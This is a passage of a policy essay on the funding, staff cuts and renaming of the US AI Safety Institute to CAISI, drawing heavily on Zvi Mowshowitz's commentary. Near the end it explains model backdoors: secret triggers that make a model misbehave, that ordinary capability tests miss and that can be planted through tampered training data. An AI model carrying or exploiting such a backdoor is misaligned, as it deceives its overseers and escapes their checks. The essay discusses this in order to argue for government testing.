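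The two sides mainly disagree about what a company would do if a test result threatened an important launch. The 2024 tests provide almost no evidence on this, because both models performed much like ones already on the market and the published results gave neither company a strong reason to delay. More companies signed agreements in 2026, but agreeing to testing does not show that a company would delay a launch for it.

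Mowshowitz wanted voluntary testing immediately and a law to back it up later. He told opponents of regulation that they should be the happiest about the agreements, because responsible behaviour by the big companies is the best argument against regulating them. He did not think that argument was good enough. In *AI #88* he repeated his view that regulation should target frontier models rather than how people use them.

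He is right that only a legal duty to submit to tests can deal with a company that refuses. But that duty would not by itself fix the problem he found in the o1 results. An agency that could block a release but had only a short time with the model would have to rely on scores that might greatly understate the model's abilities. It would also need deeper access and enough time to use it, so requiring companies to wait for results may matter as much as letting the agency block a release.

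## Funding, layoffs and the change of name, 2024–2025

The institute had very little money for longer and deeper tests. In March 2024 lawmakers set aside up to $10 million for it in a spending plan that cut NIST's total budget by more than 10 per cent, to $1.46 billion. The Washington Post, in an investigation that Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #54*, compared the institute's funding with the more than $125 million Britain had invested in AI safety.

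The British figure is a running total for all of that government's AI safety efforts, while the American one is a ceiling for a single new institute. *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers*, by the campaign group Center for AI Policy, counted the $10 million as the maximum for fiscal years 2024 and 2025 combined, or $5 million a year. If Britain also spread its money over two years, it spent about $62 million a year, roughly twelve times as much. If the American institute got its whole $10 million in one year, the ratio falls to about six. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy proposal written after the institute was renamed in 2025, put the American budget at roughly a tenth of the British one.

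The Center for AI Policy wrote in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* that the United States had announced less funding than Britain, the European Union, Canada or Singapore. But its ranking used total funding announced so far, which favours governments that pledge several years' money at once. On a yearly basis, the group still judged the American sum "middling at best".

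The White House requested more for the institute in its fiscal 2025 budget: $50 million according to the Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024), or $65 million according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #33*. The lower figure was five times the most the institute could expect from the March spending plan. Six months later, the Center for AI Policy still counted only the original $10 million.

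In March 2024, Mowshowitz complained about the government's ability to do the job at all. Alongside the Post's article he quoted the AI researcher Adam Gleave, who had seen financial regulators ask high-frequency trading firms to submit their trades on spreadsheets and did not want a repeat with AI. A week later, Mowshowitz discussed pay at the EU's AI Office, which was advertising for technical staff at about 3,900 to 4,400 euros a month. Jack Clark of Anthropic pointed out that most internships at technology companies paid over $8,000, and Mowshowitz replied that the EU "and other governments" would have to do better to keep talented people. The American institute had the same problem. At $250,000 a year per employee, $5 million would pay for 20 people and leave nothing for computing.

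NIST's decaying buildings were a less direct obstacle. The former head of its applied chemicals and materials division told the Post that staff would "tarp up the microscope" when they expected rain, and a 2023 review called the agency's approach to its employees' safety "incomplete and superficial". Leaks matter less to people who test software on rented servers, but bad internet connections and power cuts affect everyone, and a researcher choosing between NIST and an AI company would notice all of these problems.

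### An institute without a statute

The institute's legal position was also weak. Congress had funded it but had never passed a law creating it or setting out its duties. The Biden administration had founded it by executive action, so a later administration could close it, rename it or give its work to another body without asking Congress. In March 2024 the Post warned, in a passage that Mowshowitz included in *AI #54*, that the next president could easily overturn programmes like the institute.

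Many organisations wanted Congress to fix this before the election. In July 2024 fifty groups signed a letter asking the Senate Commerce Committee to authorise the institute (Federation of American Scientists, 2024). The organisers included Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, so some of the industry that the institute was meant to test also supported authorising it. Congress did not pass a law authorising it, and Trump won the election in November.

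On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. In *AI #100*, Mowshowitz noted the repeal as one of a wide variety of new orders, and pointed out that Biden's recent "diffusion" rules on AI chip exports had survived. The revocation cancelled the order's instructions to the institute but did not abolish it, because the Department of Commerce had set it up. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, left in early February. The administration also kept the institute away from that month's international AI summit in Paris.

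### The February firings

On 19 February 2025, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs imminently. It described the institute as "gutted", along with most of the staff of CHIPS for America, which subsidises semiconductor factories. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) put the number of firings at up to about 500. Some employees had already received verbal notice, but officials had not yet decided how many would go.

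Probationary employees, who have recently joined the federal government or moved to a new post there, have much weaker protection against dismissal than their colleagues. Dismissing them affects a minority of staff at an old agency, but it could affect almost everyone at an institute that had announced its leadership team only ten months earlier. Americans for Responsible Innovation said that many of the threatened staff had been hired within the past year. Because probationary employees were dismissed regardless of the work they did, the cuts removed the most staff from the fields where the government had most recently decided it needed them.

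Mowshowitz made the threatened firings the main subject of *AI #104: American State Capacity on the Brink*, which came out the next day. State capacity is a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions. He began by acknowledging that the administration had made clear it would not give up a little AI capability to gain a lot of safety, because it considered AI too important to the country's economy and military power. He disagreed with this position but could understand it up to a point. He argued that a government that held it should be even keener on policies that serve both safety and capability.

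Mowshowitz thought the institute was the obvious example. It helped companies run better voluntary tests, helped the government understand what they were building, and was key to the government's ability to use AI itself. It could also run tests involving classified information, which no private body could do properly. He called it "a pure win". He saw keeping it, even under different leadership, as the difference between a trade-off he strongly disagreed with and a wish to "watch the world burn".

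Mowshowitz did not think anyone was singling out AI safety. He wrote that the firings were "not personal" because Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) disliked the government having employees of any kind, including air traffic controllers and people who monitor bird flu. He was especially scornful about the dismissal of officials who approve medical devices that use AI, since companies still needed that approval and could no longer get it.

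This argument was well chosen for a Republican audience because people can accept it without believing in existential risk. Others made much the same case that week. Frazier (2025) wrote in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* that the layoffs would probably delay Trump's own goals for AI. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy told Fortune (2025) that the savings would be trivial and the harm to national security immense. A former senior Commerce official who had worked closely with the institute told Axios (2025) that an aversion to the word "safety" might do no short-term damage, but worried about the government losing visibility into the most powerful models.

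Mowshowitz's phrase "a pure win" goes too far, because people like Adam Thierer, who expect voluntary guidance to lead to regulation, have a reason to oppose even a voluntary testing body. Mowshowitz also called the institute the government's only way to see what was happening or to test where classified information was involved. But other agencies had some of that ability. The National Security Agency had lent specialists for the test of o1, and the Department of Energy had its own responsibility for nuclear risks. Those agencies could not easily have replaced the institute's relationships with the companies, however.

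Mowshowitz asked his readers to do whatever they could to stop the firings, and said it would help most if people who were not typical AI safety advocates spoke up. Some readers doubted that publicity was wise. One passed on advice, reportedly from someone at the institute, to leave the lobbying to people already in touch with the officials concerned. Another warned that attention from people known for worrying about existential risk could mark the institute out as "a safety thing that should be killed". That fear was reasonable, given that the institute was renamed in June and the word "safety" was dropped.

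The cuts that followed were much smaller than people had feared. Route Fifty's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees, including CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that the Department of Commerce dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST in early March, 42 of them hired under the CHIPS and Science Act. That is about a seventh of the number in the February reports. Shortly before the dismissals, a federal court in California had ruled that the government's central personnel office had no authority to order agencies to fire people. One of those dismissed complained in Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) that NIST apparently thought the ruling did not apply to it. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that a later round of fewer than 40 layoffs affected two programmes, one for small manufacturers and one on business performance.

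The same dismissed employee said that two-thirds of the CHIPS for America staff had gone. The programme lost them despite having a statute and a large budget, which the institute's supporters had been asking for. A law creating the institute would have made it harder to abolish but would not have protected staff in their first year.

The institute kept working. In mid-2025 the Federation of American Scientists wrote that it had "consistently produced rigorous model evaluations", but called its funding precarious. Mowshowitz's alarm in February was fair given the evidence he had, since Bloomberg and Axios both had sources inside the process. The outcome he called a "massive own goal" mostly did not happen at the institute, and it is hard to tell whether the protests, the court or a change of mind at the Commerce Department prevented it.

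### From US AISI to CAISI

On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that the administration was about to rename the institute. An early draft of the press release gave the renamed institute largely the same responsibilities as before, including work with other countries. The following Tuesday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name that dropped the word "Safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page lists the announcement under a headline that calls the new body "Pro-Innovation" and "Pro-Science".

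Lutnick said that national security had long been a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had never had the power to limit anyone. CAISI would be the industry's main contact in government, and would work with companies on voluntary tests and the security of their models. It would also assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. FedScoop concluded that CAISI's main role seemed "more or less the same" as the institute's.

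In *AI #119: Goodbye AISI?*, his weekly post of 5 June, Mowshowitz wrote that it was "hard to say" whether the change meant the end of the institute. He thought the institute might become an "anti-AISI" that fought every attempt to make AI secure. The change might also be a meaningless one to placate people like Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, or anything in between. He found that the actions described in the announcement's pro-innovation wording were "remarkably similar" to what the institute had already been doing. He noted that the aim of American leadership on standards was also old, and joked that the new part was trying to achieve it without setting any.

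Mowshowitz had considered a similar case in February, when the UK AISI became the AI Security Institute. He could see the appeal, since the initials stayed the same, the staff could carry on, and fewer people objected to the word "security". But he worried that a new name tends to change an institute's work, and that this one would make it easy to drop research on alignment and the loss of human control. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British institute, answered that loss of control counted as a security problem. "We shall see," Mowshowitz wrote. He also thought that the British institute was by then the only place left to do that research, so by June he may have felt that the American one had less of it to lose.

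Mowshowitz's one substantial objection to CAISI's remit was that it covered backdoors and security flaws only in foreign AI systems. CAISI was to look for backdoors (hidden features that make a system misbehave when given a secret signal), security flaws and "malign influence" in adversaries' systems. He thought this was excellent, but argued that the government would also need to know if OpenAI put a backdoor in a model or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had a security flaw. He expected the reply that standards for American companies must be entirely voluntary, which he called "rather silly" and beside the point. CAISI planned to test foreign models after their release, and he wanted it to do at least the same with American ones. He allowed that Lutnick might agree with him and have chosen the wording because it sounded patriotic.

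The objection is a good one. CAISI still planned to assess what American models could do, but a test of a model's skill at cyberattacks will not normally reveal a backdoor, because the tester does not know the signal that triggers it. Finding a backdoor requires a deliberate search. An American model could also acquire one without its developer's knowledge if an employee or a foreign intelligence service tampered with the training data.

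### Continuity or a change of priorities

Other observers were more certain than Mowshowitz. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the change as the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" and credited bipartisan support from lawmakers, industry and the public. His organisation had campaigned to make the institute permanent, and Congress is easier to persuade to protect a body that both parties appear to support. But he had evidence for his account. The House committee on competition with China had written to Lutnick about the institute's importance for understanding Chinese progress in AI, and members of both parties introduced bills to put CAISI into law.

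*Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) argued that the new name marked a deeper change in what the country wanted from AI. This is compatible with MacKenzie's account. The same staff can run the same tests for a new reason, but the reason matters when they choose what to test next. A centre that has to justify itself by pointing to competition with China will probably give priority to testing Chinese models, and it might leave out issues such as the one Mowshowitz raised about backdoors.

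Dean Ball, a policy analyst generally sceptical of AI regulation, had already argued in *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the government should keep the institute and increase its funding. He wrote that the government needed a strong ability to judge whether frontier models could cause catastrophic harm "in the hands of determined malicious actors", and that the institute did this work. If the administration closed it, he argued, the government would have to go to a lot of trouble to rebuild it. In the longer run, he hoped the institute would help advanced AI spread through the economy by evaluating many kinds of capabilities, without becoming a regulator itself.

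Ball and Mowshowitz wanted the same institute in 2025 for partly different reasons. Ball's case rests on misuse, meaning people deliberately using models to do harm. Mowshowitz shares that concern but most fears a system that nobody controls. CAISI's remit kept nearly everything important to Ball's case, but a centre could carry it out perfectly and still miss the danger Mowshowitz fears most. Ball's narrower case had the better chance with this administration, and he went on to help write its AI Action Plan, which was published the month after the renaming and gave CAISI several new tasks.

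### CAISI in 2026

By the spring of 2026, the administration had returned to the idea of reviewing new models before release, which it had earlier discarded. It was considering a working group of officials and technology executives that might propose a formal government review, according to New York Times reporting quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Platformer's writer noted that Trump officials had once mocked the idea. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May. Mowshowitz had set up prediction markets in 2024 on two of these companies and on Meta.

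Mowshowitz attributed the change to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, from the same month, he wrote that events were forcing the administration, "kicking and screaming", to accept that catastrophic risks were real and that it needed a role in supervising releases. Commerce was now deciding who got access to the world's most powerful model, and was fighting the intelligence agencies over who should be in charge.

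Those events are strong evidence against reading June 2025 as an end. They also support the argument of *AI #104*, because an administration with no interest in AI safety found within fifteen months that it needed people who could test a model. It is still unclear whether CAISI will do that testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* notes that *Executive Order 14409* assigns the benchmarking of models to several agencies. One proposal it describes would bring in federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already work with those agencies and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess.

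CAISI remained short of money for its part of the work. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, put CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, at least 50% more than the AI Safety Institute could have received in any year under the 2024 plan. The think tank estimated that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to complete all its tasks under the AI Action Plan for preparing the country for advanced AI.
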